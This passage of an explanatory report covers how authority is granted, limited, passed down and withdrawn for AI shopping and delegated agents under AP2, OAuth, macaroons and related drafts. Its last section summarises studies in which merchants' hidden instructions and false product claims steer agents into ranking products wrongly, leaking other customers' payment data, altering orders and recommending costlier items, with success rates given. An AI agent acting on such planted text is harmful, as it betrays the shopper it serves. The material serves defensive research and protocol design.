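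Their timestamps give the signing time as 02:12:37 UTC on April 28, 2026. Thirteen seconds later, the agent signs a closed Payment Mandate for $199 on a card ending in 4242. Six seconds after that, it signs a closed Checkout Mandate for the same order. Every constraint is satisfied, so the sale can go ahead.

Other orders would fail, for different reasons:

| What the agent tries to buy | Result |
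|---|---|
| The same sneakers for $205 | The payment side rejects the amount |
| Two pairs for a total of $180 | The merchant rejects the quantity |
| The same sneakers for $150 at another store | The store isn't on either list |
| The same sneakers for $199 the next morning | Both open mandates have expired |

The $200 limit applies to one payment. For repeat purchases, AP2 has a separate budget constraint. If a person allows 12 monthly orders with a total budget of $1,000 and the agent has already spent $990, a $20 order should fail. No single mandate shows that the order would exceed the budget, so the company checking the budget has to keep a running total.

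AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish the task. An hour is enough to buy sneakers that are in stock. A person who wants the agent to wait for a price drop may need a mandate that lasts for weeks, during which they could change their mind or buy the sneakers elsewhere. AP2 advises agent providers to offer a way to manage active mandates, much like a list of subscriptions.

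In the shirt dispute, the shopper told the agent only to search, so they would not have signed a Checkout Mandate. A merchant following AP2 would have refused the order. But the protocol doesn't help at a store that doesn't ask for mandates, where an agent with a saved login could still buy the shirt.

### What changed from the first version

The first version of AP2 had three mandates. An Intent Mandate covered purchases made while the person was absent. It held an expiry time and a plain-language description of the request, which the agent wrote and the person confirmed. Other fields, such as merchants and item numbers, were optional. A Cart Mandate covered an exact order that the person was present to approve. A Payment Mandate showed the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the person was present.

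In version 0.2, the open Checkout Mandate takes over most of the Intent Mandate's functions, and the closed Checkout Mandate replaces the Cart Mandate. The Payment Mandate now has an open form too, so a wallet can check spending limits itself.

This makes automatic checks more reliable, since software can't easily check a purchase against a request like "nice running shoes, not too expensive". But neither of the new mandates has a standard field for a description in ordinary language. A judge who wants to know what the person asked for will need the conversation, which the provider may have deleted.

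Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, where two working groups will continue to develop it. The specification is still early and could change considerably. Its documentation includes sample code for card and digital-currency payments but not the number of stores that accept mandates.

In March 2026, Mastercard introduced a similar format, Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. It uses a chain of up to three signatures. The card issuer vouches for the person's key, the person signs the limits, and the agent signs the purchase if the person isn't there to sign it. This resembles AP2's first arrangement, in which an outside issuer vouches for the key. The bank that handles a later dispute would not have to take the agent provider's word that the person approved. Mastercard has also contributed its format to FIDO, so the two may converge.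 Figures on how many real purchases use either format are hard to find.

### Signing the provider's instructions as well

A mandate limits what the agent can buy, but the person usually can't see the provider's instructions to the agent. A provider could tell the agent to favor a partner's store, and every purchase could still satisfy the mandate.

Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, proposes to include those instructions in the grant. Nelson's company, Authproof, offers a service based on the protocol. The person signs a "delegation receipt" with these main parts:

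- **Scope:** the operations the agent may perform and the resources it may use, such as reading a calendar. The agent may not do anything that isn't listed.
- **Boundaries:** actions that stay forbidden whatever the provider later tells the agent.
- **Time window:** when the authority starts and ends.
- **Instruction hash:** a hash of the provider's instructions to the agent at the time of signing.
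- **Model commitment:** an optional hash that identifies the model, its version and its settings.

The signed receipt then goes to an append-only log, which accepts new entries but is designed to expose changes to old ones. The agent can't start until the log confirms the entry and its time. A provider therefore can't produce a backdated receipt after a complaint.

Suppose a traveler signs a receipt when the provider's instructions are "choose the cheapest suitable flight". If the provider changes them to "prefer our partner airlines", the hash no longer matches and the agent must stop. If the provider swaps in a different model, the model commitment should no longer match either.

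The drawback is that any change to the instructions, even correcting a typo, causes a hash mismatch. A provider that updates them every week would have to ask every user for a new signature every week.

Delegation receipts cover more kinds of action than AP2, including emails and calendar changes, but are less precise about purchases. The standard fields contain an operation and a resource. A price limit would have to go into an optional field whose contents the draft doesn't specify.

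Nelson has also weakened the main claim. In the first version, dated April 26, 2026, Nelson wrote that the protocol "removes the operator as a trusted third party", where the operator is the agent provider. Nelson kept this wording in the May 19 version, but changed it on May 21 to "reduces reliance on the operator".

The draft does not explain the change, but its design shows why the first claim was too strong. The user's key stops the provider from forging a receipt, but the provider still presents the proposed limits and instructions to the user, and its agent makes the checks before each action. The June draft warns that a compromised agent could get permission for an action and then ignore the limits.

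The instruction hash has a similar weakness. Someone has to supply the current instructions for comparison, and a dishonest provider could supply the old text while giving the agent new instructions. Nelson proposes running the agent on special hardware that can attest to the software it is running, with further controls in the operating system. Authproof's prototype still uses a software stand-in for the hardware check.

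The June draft's introduction still claims that the public log can prove that a provider departed from its instructions "without additional trust assumptions". This claim is hard to reconcile with the need for special hardware.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, hosts the draft but has not endorsed it. Anyone can submit a draft. In May, Nelson asked one of the IETF's mailing lists for feedback in *Individual Submission — draft-nelson-agent-delegation-receipts* (2026). The June version expires on December 15, 2026. Authproof describes its implementation as an alpha prototype. A related draft, *EP Authorization Receipts* (IETF, 2026), covers approvals inside organizations and is meant to complement Nelson's.

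### Recording the terms the agent accepts

A purchase usually comes with terms the person never mentioned, such as a cancellation fee or a promise to arbitrate disputes. Someone who tells an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000 has approved a budget but not every choice the agent makes within it, as PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) points out.

The Legal Context Protocol is meant to record those terms. The American Arbitration Association, which administers private arbitrations, and the technology company Integra Ledger released it on June 24, 2026, according to Four Pillars. In its introduction to the protocol, the association argues that people who make deals leave behind drafts, messages and contracts, but the record of a deal between agents may be partial or missing.

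At its simplest, the Legal Context Protocol is one small file at a standard address on a company's website. Its document *The Standard* requires only one field in the file, which points to the company's legal terms. An agent fetches the file, reads the terms and decides whether to go ahead. At this level, the protocol treats going ahead as consent, with no hash or signature.

That makes the terms easier to find but doesn't prove what they were. If a hotel raises its cancellation fee from $50 to $500 after a booking, the file will point to the new terms. The Legal Context Protocol acknowledges that this favors whichever side kept better records, usually the larger one. Its second level adds a hash of the terms to the transaction. If the hotel later produces the $500 version, its hash won't match the recorded one. But a hash can't recreate a lost document, so the traveler's side still has to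 keep a copy of the original terms.

Higher levels add signatures and storage. According to PYMNTS, the protocol can also halt an expensive or unfamiliar purchase until a person signs off.

Even a perfect record of the terms doesn't show that whoever accepted them had authority to do so, just as the lawyer's signature in *Toal v. Tardif* didn't show that the lawyer had authority to sign. The paper describing the protocol concedes that no binding legal authority settles whether an agent's acceptance at the first level binds the person it acts for. A principal could reduce the doubt by stating in the grant whether the agent may accept arbitration clauses, automatic renewals or cancellation fees above a certain amount.

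Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix B* describes the protocol as complementary to AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Combining them makes sense because a mandate shows what the person allowed, and the terms record shows what the agent agreed to. The protocol is free to use, and its founders plan to hand it to a neutral foundation, according to Trinsic's *AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*. The digital-currency company Circle is a founding contributor, but its support doesn't show that many stores have published the file. The arbitration association earns fees from arbitrations, so it has an interest in agents accepting arbitration clauses.

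### When the agent misunderstands the request

Suppose a shopper tells an agent to spend "fifteen dollars at most" on a gift and the agent hears "fifty". It drafts a mandate with a $50 limit, the shopper approves the screen without noticing, and the agent buys a $45 scarf. Both signatures are valid and the price is within the limit, so nothing in the mandate indicates a mistake.

The error shows up only when someone compares the mandate with the original request. If the speech software transcribed the number incorrectly, only the audio will have the right one. A provider should therefore keep the audio as well as the transcript, and any hash of the request that it shares should cover both.

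The approval screen offers the best chance to catch an agent's misunderstanding of what the person wants. Under AP2, the agent must repeat back its understanding of the request before it buys something in the person's absence. The screen could also mark which limits the agent inferred. People are more likely to correct a wrong size if the screen shows "Size 9 (from your last order)" instead of just "Size 9".

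A record of the confirmation screen also helps show what the person approved. In one AP2 example, an agent sends a wallet a request to approve the purchase of a $150 pet rabbit. The request includes the mandates and the text for the confirmation screen. The wallet can sign both, so someone could later check whether the text matched the mandates. A well-designed wallet would compare them before showing the screen.

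Fixed code can also get a limit wrong. AP2 defines the amount constraint in cents, so 20000 means $200, but the short example beside the definition uses 100.50. One developer might read that as $100.50 and another as about a dollar. The approval screen and the payment check need to interpret the amount the same way, or the wallet will enforce a different limit from the one the person approved.

### When the limits are too vague

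Some requests don't fit into fields. One of AP2's examples is to buy two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. The built-in constraints can cover the number of tickets and the price, but not closeness. If the seller has published its ticket types, the agent could list the acceptable ones for the person to approve. Otherwise the agent will have to use its own judgment within the $1,000 limit.

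AP2 makes the list of constraints optional, so a mandate can be valid with hardly any limits. Anyone who reads such a mandate can at least see that it lists no items or stores. In a dispute over the seats, a seller could argue that the person signed a broad mandate and that the purchase fell within it. The person could reply that the agent had clearer instructions, but would need a record of the conversation with the agent to prove it.

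A good approval screen would show the limits a person has not set as clearly as the ones they have. "Any seat, no refund required, up to $1,000" is more alarming than a screen that shows only the price. When a request is this loose, sellers can also require the person to approve the exact order.

Nelson suggests a rehearsal for tasks whose limits are hard to predict. The agent first tries the task in a closed test environment with no access to real accounts, and software records what it tries to use. The person then reviews a plain-language summary and signs only what they accept. This should produce a more realistic list of permissions than guessing, but the list may include more than the task needs because it reflects what the agent tried to do. For example, if the agent read every email to find one flight confirmation, the list would include access to the whole inbox.

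A permission that looks exact can still allow more than the person intended. Nelson gives the example of someone who lets an agent write to a calendar without meaning to let it delete every event.

### When people approve without reading

Most available data on approvals comes from coding agents, which often ask permission before they change files or run commands. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's earlier study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

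An approval rate of 93% doesn't show whether people read the requests, because they could have refused exactly the 7% that were bad or refused 7% at random. The share of wrong requests that people reject would be a more useful measure. A provider could estimate it by occasionally showing volunteers a mandate that contains a deliberate mistake. Shoppers may also be more careful with their own money than programmers are with routine commands.

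A careless approval looks the same as a careful one in the record unless the provider also saves when the screen appeared and when the person approved it. A fingerprint shows that the person was there, but not that they read the screen. If a dense page of limits appeared at 9:00:00 and the person approved it at 9:00:01, they can hardly have read it. Twenty approvals in a minute would also suggest that the person wasn't reading. AP2's mandates can include the time they were created but have no standard field for when the screen appeared.

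A provider may benefit when users tire of reviewing requests. Nelson warns that it could send many small requests in quick succession until people approve them automatically, and recommends a minimum interval between requests. Asking for approval only when the stakes justify it would help more. Approving a large payment could require typing the amount or choosing the payee from a list, since both are harder to do without looking.

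### When one approval covers many purchases

People can avoid repeated requests by approving a series of actions at once, but they may lose track of what they have allowed. AP2 lets an agent reuse an open Payment Mandate daily, weekly, monthly or on demand, with an optional limit on the number of uses. A person who approves an on-demand mandate for groceries might remember it as permission for one delivery.

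This is similar to the bundled consents in telemarketing, except that a mandate can include a budget. Each closed mandate also includes a hash that links it to its open mandate. An investigator can therefore find and count all the purchases made under one approval, provided that someone kept all the closed mandates.

The total budget is the most important limit on a series of orders, but an expiry date and a maximum number of orders also help. Notifying the person after each delivery helps too, because they are likely to notice one they didn't want. Unrelated purposes should have separate approvals. A mandate for $400 of groceries a month at two named stores is easier to understand than one for $400 of "household spending", which could also cover a television.

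## Tying the approval to one agent and passing it on

An open AP2 mandate includes the public key of the one agent that may use it. The usual way to connect an agent to an account is older and less strict. The person clicks "Allow" once, and the agent's software receives an OAuth access token. The agent that bought the unwanted shirt had a token like this.

### What an access token proves

OAuth is the standard behind most "Connect your account" buttons. It lets one company's software use an account at another company without learning the password:

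1. The agent's app sends the shopper to the store's login page, with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. The shopper logs in and approves the list.
3. The store sends the app a one-time code, which the app exchanges for an access token.
4. The app attaches the token to each request, and the store checks it before responding.

South and colleagues point out that OAuth's designers wanted access to continue while the user was away. A typical use is a calendar service that reads a traveler's itinerary from an airline. Ongoing access does little harm when the software only reads flight times, but an agent can also spend money.

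The token in the shirt dispute might contain these fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| User | Shopper 4821 |
| App | The agent provider's shopping app |
| Intended recipient | The store |
| Permissions | View products, place orders |
| Expires | 3:00 pm today |

Nothing here reflects the instruction to find a shirt without buying it. The expiry time is also easy to misread. An access token often lasts an hour or less, but the app usually has a refresh token too, which it can use to get new access tokens for weeks or months without involving the shopper. A token the store issued at 2:00 pm today may depend on an approval the shopper clicked in October.

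The token is therefore good evidence that the shopper once connected the app, but not that they authorized today's task. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) state formally in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* that neither authenticating an agent nor delegating a power to it implies that a particular request is authorized. Authorization also depends on the action, the item or account it affects, the circumstances, the time and the version of the rules in force.

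The store's log may record even less than the token does. If the log keeps only the user field, the entry will read "shopper 4821 placed an order" whether the shopper or the agent placed it.

An agent that works through a web browser may not use a token. Instead, it may click through the site in the shopper's logged-in session, which bypasses OAuth's controls. A proposed standard called Web Bot Auth would let such an agent sign its web requests, according to South's paper for the OpenID Foundation. The signature would let the site identify the company behind the agent, but it wouldn't show what the shopper had allowed.

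### Four repairs

Engineers can fix much of this with existing specifications, and each fix addresses a different weakness. McGuinness (2026) lists several of these specifications in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*.

The token should name both the user and the agent. Under OAuth's token exchange rules, the "sub" (subject) field can name the user and the "act" (actor) field can name whoever is acting for them. The store can then log "agent 17 for shopper 4821". *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft by engineers from companies including OpenAI, Amazon and Okta, requires every agent to have a unique identifier.

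Naming the agent doesn't help if someone steals the token, because anyone who has a copy of an ordinary access token can use it. If a copy leaks through a crash report and a thief buys things with it, the purchases will appear in the log under the agent's name.

Binding the token to a key prevents someone who steals the token from using it. The agent's software generates a key pair and sends the public key when it asks for a token. The server puts a hash of that public key in the token. With each request, the software uses the private key to sign a short statement that includes the web address and the time. A thief who has the token but not the private key can't sign this statement.

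DPoP, a common form of this check, covers the address of the request but not its contents, so it can show that agent 17 sent something to the checkout page but not whether the order was for one shirt or ten. Kasselman and colleagues describe a method in which the agent's signature also covers a hash of the contents. This signature is much better evidence if the store keeps it with the order.

The draft forbids giving the language model any credentials, including the signing key, because hidden instructions could cause the model to reveal or misuse them. The ordinary software around the model signs requests instead, so a signature shows which system sent a request but not what led the model to make it.

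The third repair is to limit the token to one transaction. An extension to OAuth lets an app request a structured permission, such as paying $30 to a named store, instead of general access to checkout. The user approves those details, and the server puts them in the token.

Kasselman and colleagues also recommend transaction tokens, which protect a request as it moves between a company's internal systems. When an order arrives, the store exchanges the agent's access token for a new one that contains the amount and a unique transaction number. Someone who steals the new token can't raise the amount or use it for another order. But the store creates this token from the request it received, so if the agent wrongly orders a shirt, the token will describe that wrong order.

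Finally, tokens should expire quickly, so that a stolen one soon stops working. The underlying grant needs an end date too, because otherwise the software may be able to keep renewing its token under an old approval. An agent that sends ten requests a second could still send 3,000 before a five-minute token expires, so South's paper suggests limiting the number of operations as well as the time.

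With all four repairs, the store could refuse the shirt order if the shopper's grant excluded buying. But it would need to see the grant's limits, and a store that knows a shopper will pay $200 has a reason to quote $199. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández built a prototype around zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. In principle, an agent could prove that a price was within the limit without disclosing the limit. The prototype doesn't yet account for the circumstances of a request, and it doesn't confirm that the agent carries out the same action that passed the check.

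### A credential for the delegation

South and colleagues propose a more complete record of who delegated what to whom. It builds on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that many "Sign in with" buttons use, and consists of three linked tokens:

- **The user's ID token** comes from a login provider, such as Google, and identifies the person.
- **The agent-ID token** identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
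- **The delegation token** gives this agent authority from this person. It can set out the purpose and limits, when the authority ends and where to check for a withdrawal.

The person signs the delegation token, which includes references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes. If someone attaches it to a different agent or user, the check fails. In ordinary OAuth, the server signs the token, and the person only clicks to approve, which the server records. The agent-ID token would also have helped in the telemedicine example, because the portal could have detected that the agent couldn't process video and asked a person to review the recording.

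As with AP2's mandates, a language model drafts the rules and the person approves them. In one example, a user allows an agent to read and change the folders for "projectAlpha" but not the financial ones, and the model turns this into a list of permitted and forbidden folders.

South and colleagues recommend basing these rules on resources, such as files and accounts, because software can easily check whether a folder is on a list. Checking whether an action is part of "drafting a financial report" is much harder. For the shirt, a rule that allowed access to the product catalog and blocked checkout would have been enough.

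The translation can still go wrong. Suppose a folder called "alpha-invoices" contains financial records, but the model permits access to it because its name doesn't include the word "financial". The user may not notice the mistake in a list of 80 folders. A correct list may also become wrong when someone adds new folders. And hidden instructions could lead the model to write a rule that allows too much.

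The design also reduces privacy because the login provider can see which services the agent visits and may be able to build a detailed profile of the person.

Sometimes an agent needs permission for something its grant doesn't cover, perhaps while the person is away. South's OpenID paper recommends a protocol called CIBA, in which the server sends a request describing the action to the person's phone. The agent can do other work while it waits. Kasselman and colleagues add that clicking "yes" in the agent's own window doesn't count as authorization until it leads to a grant from the authorization server, which provides evidence in the form of a record outside the agent.

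*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* calls the overall arrangement an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), which is a model of how existing standards fit together, not a product. The draft does not cover how to turn a person's request into permissions, the step that failed in the shirt purchase. The IETF's status page shows that a working group has adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version.

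There are still many competing proposals. The IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), itself an early draft, refers to several dozen others on agent identity or delegation. It also notes that no standard defines a portable record of which agent used whose credential, for what, and through which chain.

### When agents hire other agents

Suppose a person asks an agent to plan a weekend away. The agent passes the hotel booking to a second agent and the train booking to a third. The hotel then receives a request from an agent the person has never heard of.

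A draft hosted by the IETF uses the example of a rental service to explain what a business in this position needs. The business needs proof that the authority came from the person, and assurance that no agent along the way gave itself more authority than it received. It also has to be able to check both without contacting everyone involved.

The "act" field can list the earlier agents in a chain, but Asor notes in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (2026) that this history is only informational. The hotel could see that the travel agent passed the task to the hotel agent, but not whether the hotel agent's authority is narrower than the travel agent's. In *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues propose a separate field with a verifiable record of each step.

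Each agent can ask the authorization server for a narrower token to pass on, and the server can refuse to issue a wider one. This adds a delay at every step and requires a server that every company in the chain trusts. Reece (2026) observes in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing mechanisms were meant for a single organization's systems and a few steps.

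The alternative is a token whose permissions its holder can narrow without asking anyone. The best-known example is the macaroon, which Google researchers introduced in 2014. It uses a keyed hash, written here as H(key, text), which combines a secret key with some text. Nobody can compute the result without the key or work out the key from the result.

A travel site that sells both hotel rooms and train tickets could use a macaroon like this:

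1. The site has a secret key, K. It computes T₀ = H(K, "trip 88") and gives the travel agent the label "trip 88" and T₀.
2. The travel agent adds a restriction by computing T₁ = H(T₀, "hotels only"). It gives the hotel agent the label, the restriction and T₁, but keeps T₀ to itself.
3. The hotel agent can add another restriction by computing T₂ = H(T₁, "at most $150"), and pass the result to a fourth agent.
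4. When a request arrives, the site starts from K and repeats each step. It accepts the request only if its final value matches and the request satisfies every restriction.

A holder can add restrictions to the grant but can't remove them. Suppose the hotel agent tries to remove "hotels only" so that it can buy train tickets. It would have to present T₀, the value from before the restriction, but it has only T₁ and would need to reverse the hash to recover T₀. Adding "trains allowed" wouldn't help either, because the site would still enforce "hotels only".

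Macaroons work well for controlling access but less well as evidence. Checking one requires K, and anyone with K can also forge one. If the site and the traveler disagree about the restrictions, the site could have forged the version it shows the court. It's also impossible to tell from the final value which agent added which restriction. Biscuits, a newer type of token, use public-key signatures, so outsiders can check them without being able to forge them.

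### Recording a chain or enforcing it

Two recent designs show a choice between explaining what happened along a chain and preventing agents from exceeding their authority.

*Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a token that starts with the person's request and the limits they declared. Each time an agent passes on the task, the token gains an entry, called a hop, with a signature that covers everything before it. An auditor with one public key can later check that nobody has altered the entries.

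Each hop can also include the agent's summary of the task as it understood it. This is useful because a request can change gradually without any agent exceeding its permissions. Dalugoda compares this to an intern who goes out for a coffee and returns with a pound of beans. If the agents' summaries were accurate, an investigator might be able to use the HDP record to find the step where the meaning of "coffee" changed.

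In the current version, the token's issuer signs every hop with the same key, so a valid signature shows that the issuer recorded a delegation, but not that the receiving agent accepted it. Valid signatures also don't rule out that someone has removed the last hops.

HDP doesn't block unauthorized actions. If an agent acts after its authority has ended, HDP only helps an auditor discover this later. Earlier versions let a service check the token before acting, but the October 2026 version removed those checks. It forbids services from using the token to allow or refuse a request, because a second access check would give attackers another target.

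*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) enforces the principal's approval with a proxy, a program that sits between an agent and the tools it uses. The principal signs a mandate that lists the permitted tools and the limits on each. For every request, the proxy follows fixed rules to decide whether to allow it, block it or ask a person to confirm. The tools accept connections only from the proxy, so the agent can't bypass it.

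An agent can pass on part of its mandate if the principal allows this. Write Σ for the set of permitted actions, Γ for the conditions on them and V for the period of validity. The new mandate, marked with a prime, is valid only if:

Σ′ ⊆ Σ, Γ′ ⊇ Γ and V′ ⊆ V

The second agent can take the same actions or fewer, under the same conditions or additional ones, for the same period or a shorter one. An action that required a person's confirmation must still require it. The proxy checks every signature and every step in the chain.

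Mandato's chain proves authority better than HDP does, because each signed mandate gives the next agent its power instead of only describing it. But Mandato works only where an organization can put all its tools behind the proxy. A hotel in another country probably won't agree to accept connections only from one traveler's proxy. HDP is easier to use across organizations, since the hotel needs only a public key to check it. Neither has much of a track record. Mandato is still being built and has no measured results, and HDP's sample software doesn't yet include the October changes.

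### Two $300 limits and a $600 bill

Narrowing each grant doesn't stop the agents from exceeding the original limit together. Suppose the person gives the travel agent $300 for the whole weekend. The travel agent doesn't know how the cost will split between the room and the train, so it gives the hotel agent and the train agent a limit of $300 each. The hotel agent books a $300 room and the train agent buys $300 of tickets, for a total of $600.

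Neither agent received more than the travel agent had, and neither exceeded its own limit. Every signature is valid, but the person has still spent $600.

The narrowing rule compares each new grant with the one above it, so it limits each agent to $300, but the person wanted to limit the total to $300. With n agents, the total can reach n × $300. If the hotel and train agents each pass their full limit to two more agents, those four can spend $1,200. Asor's draft would limit the size, scope and time of each delegation and compare each token with the one before it, but that comparison alone would still approve the $300 limits for both the hotel and train agents.

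The travel agent could instead divide the $300, giving the hotel agent a limit of $200 and the train agent a limit of $100. Neither agent then has to track the other's spending. But a $210 room would be refused even if the train cost only $60. The hotel also can't tell whether the travel agent has given the train agent a $200 limit too, so someone still has to check that the limits total no more than $300.

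A shared counter is more flexible. It starts at $300, and each agent must reserve money before it buys. If the hotel agent reserves $180, the counter falls to $120, and a request for $150 of train tickets fails. If the hotel booking fails, the $180 goes back to the counter. The counter has to check the balance and subtract the amount in a single step, or two simultaneous requests could both pass when the balance can't cover both.

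The drawbacks are that every purchase needs a connection to the counter, an outage stops all spending, and whoever runs the counter learns about every purchase. For payments, a suitable operator often already exists. If both agents use the same virtual card with a $300 total limit, the card issuer can keep the count. This doesn't help when the agents pay in different ways, or when the limit is on something other than money, such as a maximum of five emails.

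Mandato has counters for total spending, but according to Racioppi, how they should work with delegation is an open design question. How to handle conflicting limits from different organizations is also unresolved.

To discover the overspending later, an investigator needs records that share a reference to the original $300 grant, because the hotel's and the railway's records would each look proper on their own. The counter's record should include the balance before and after each reservation, so the investigator can see which purchase, if any, broke the limit.

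### Withdrawing authority

People also change their minds. Suppose the person cancels the trip at 2:00 pm and the train agent tries to buy tickets at 2:04. Whether the purchase goes through depends on how the railway finds out about the cancellation:

| Method | What happens at 2:04 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry alone, with a token valid from 1:58 to 2:08 | The purchase succeeds | Frequent renewals |
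| A status list from 1:55 that the railway updates every 15 minutes | The purchase succeeds | A gap between updates |
| An online check before each purchase | The purchase fails | Delay, outages and less privacy |
| A notice that the issuer sends at 2:00 | The purchase fails if the notice has arrived | Every company has to connect to the system |

Expiry is the simplest method, because the railway only has to check the token's expiry time against a clock. But the issuer has to stop renewing the token when the person withdraws permission. Canceling an access token achieves little if the app still has a refresh token, because it can use it to get another access token immediately. South's OpenID paper warns that an agent may keep its registration after someone revokes its access, so a compromised agent needs complete removal.

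A status list is a file in which each grant has a position, marked 0 if the grant is valid and 1 if someone has withdrawn it. A list of a million grants takes up 125 kilobytes before compression. The railway downloads the entire list, so the issuer doesn't learn which grant it is checking. However, the railway won't learn of a withdrawal until its next download. If downloads are 15 minutes apart, an agent making one $30 purchase a minute could spend $450 after its grant is withdrawn. A limit of two purchases would reduce this to $60.

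In an online check, the railway asks the issuer whether the token is still active. The answer is current, but the issuer learns where the agent is shopping, and purchases may stop if the issuer's server goes down. Very frequent checks increase this dependence on the server. HDP's documentation on pkgstats describes a rival protocol in which agents check a central registry every five seconds and can't safely act if they can't reach it. That description comes from a competitor with an interest in making the protocol look impractical, but relying on a central server is a real problem.

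Companies can avoid constant checking by notifying one another when a session has ended or a risk has increased. Kasselman and colleagues recommend the Shared Signals Framework, a standard way to send these notices. A company that receives one must act on it "without undue delay", which leaves room for argument about the purchase at 2:04.

A relying party also has to decide what to do when its revocation data is out of date. Mandato blocks the request if the data is older than a set limit. This is sensible for a $20,000 payment but irritating for a train ticket. A relying party could instead accept small purchases based on expiry and a spending limit, and check revocation online only for actions that are large or hard to undo.

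Approval is harder to withdraw once it has been passed down a chain of agents. If the travel agent narrowed its token offline, the issuer may not know that the hotel and train agents exist. South's paper finds no clear way to pass a withdrawal down such a chain immediately. One remedy is to include the original grant's identifier in every token in the chain and have the relying party check it along with the token. With the macaroon, the site can refuse everything labeled "trip 88", however many restrictions the agents have added.

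### Proving that authority was live

In a dispute about the 2:04 purchase, the person can show that they canceled at 2:00, and the railway can show that its latest list still had the grant as valid. Both can be right. Apparent authority may protect a seller who hadn't heard about a withdrawal, so the record has to show what the railway could have known as well as what the person did. It should include:

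- the identifiers of the original grant and of every grant passed down from it to the agent that acted
- the time of the action and the amount or number of uses that remained
- the result of the last status check, when the issuer produced it, and how long the railway could rely on it
- the time of any withdrawal, when the issuer received it and when it told others

The minimum audit record that Kasselman and colleagues require includes the agent, the user, the action, the decision, the time and any withdrawal. It doesn't specifically include the limits of the grant or the age of the status information, so a log could meet the minimum and still leave the 2:04 dispute unresolved.

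The railway has to save the status result at the time, preferably with the issuer's signature, because looking up the grant six months later will show only that it is no longer valid. Frequently replacing signing keys makes a system safer against theft, but someone has to keep the old public keys, along with evidence of whose they were and when they were in use, so that signatures made with them can still be checked.

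Security advice can also conflict with the need for evidence. Kasselman and colleagues advise services to log a token's identifier or hash instead of the full token, because anyone who steals a log could use the tokens in it. But a hash can show what the agent was allowed to do only if someone has kept the token it came from. The issuer could store each token without the signature that makes it usable. The railway's log would then identify the token, and the issuer's copy would show what the token allowed the agent to do.

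## Valid signatures on purchases the person did not want

Suppose a shopper asks an agent for an electric kettle with temperature control, for no more than $100. An online marketplace lists two that fit, at $60 and $95. The seller of the $95 kettle falsely states in its description that the $60 model is no longer made and that this one replaces it. The agent accepts this, tells the shopper that the $60 kettle is no longer made, and recommends the $95 one, which the shopper approves.

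The seller signs an order for one kettle at $95, the listed price. The shopper's signature matches that order, the amount is under the limit, and the money goes to the right seller, so every check in AP2 succeeds. Anyone who looks at the mandates later will find an authorized purchase and no record of the $60 kettle or the false sentence.

Nobody had to forge a signature or steal a key. The seller influenced the choice before there was anything to sign.

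### How often the steering works

The first published attacks of this kind on AP2 date from January 2026. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping system on the protocol's first version with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. In every ranking trial, they asked it for basketball shoes to wear outdoors. In ten normal trials, it never put an irrelevant product first. When they hid an instruction in one product's description, that product came first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the request. In a separate test, a malicious user extracted other customers' data from the system in two of ten attempts.

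Ten trials of one request on one model show that an attack is possible, but not how often it would work. Two successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 6% to 51%. The shoe test also measured only how the model ranked products, not whether the promoted product ended up in a signed order.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a much larger study on AP2's own sample software, version 0.2. They assumed an honest user and a merchant who writes misleading text, and tested three kinds of steering:

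| What the merchant's text gets the agent to do | Success rate | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Look up another customer's payment methods | 90% of 50 trials | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Change the order, for example by adding an item or raising a price | 56% of 50 trials | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Recommend a more expensive product because of a false statement | 73.3% of 90 trials | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |

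Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is the default model in AP2's samples, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is its successor. The false statements worked 23.3% of the time on the older model and about three times as often on the newer one, so upgrading would have made the agent easier to mislead.

The table's success rates for the lookup and order attacks are for versions with refined wording. Over three rounds of rewording, the lookup attack's success rate rose from 32% to 60% to 90%, and the order attack's from 14% to 34% to 56%. A dishonest seller could refine its wording too, but its first attempt would probably have a lower success rate than the table shows.

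False statements in a product description are harder for a model to resist than instructions. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions there, but a useful shopping agent has to act on true statements about stock. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed instructions to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios, but acted on false statements in 9 of 32. The two sets of scenarios differed, so this is only a rough comparison.

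The false statements worked between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time on seventeen Google models. Paying for a more capable model didn't help much, since the statements worked on two of Google's Pro models 61.9% and 67.1% of the time. The rate was 41.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and only 1.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 would ask the merchant whether the cheaper product was available, decline to recommend the unfamiliar brand, or suggest a third option. So a model can learn to check such statements. But these results apply to particular versions, and a store or bank can't tell from an AP2 mandate which model did the shopping.

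Louck and colleagues also tested Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the false statement into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant fetched the same statement from a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all twelve trials. It never did so in twelve trials with a page that lacked the statement. There were few trials, but the difference is large, and a seller's text normally reaches an agent through a web page.

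### Checking the order against the listing

Louck and colleagues propose a defense called A-VIP, which has a different check for each kind of steering:

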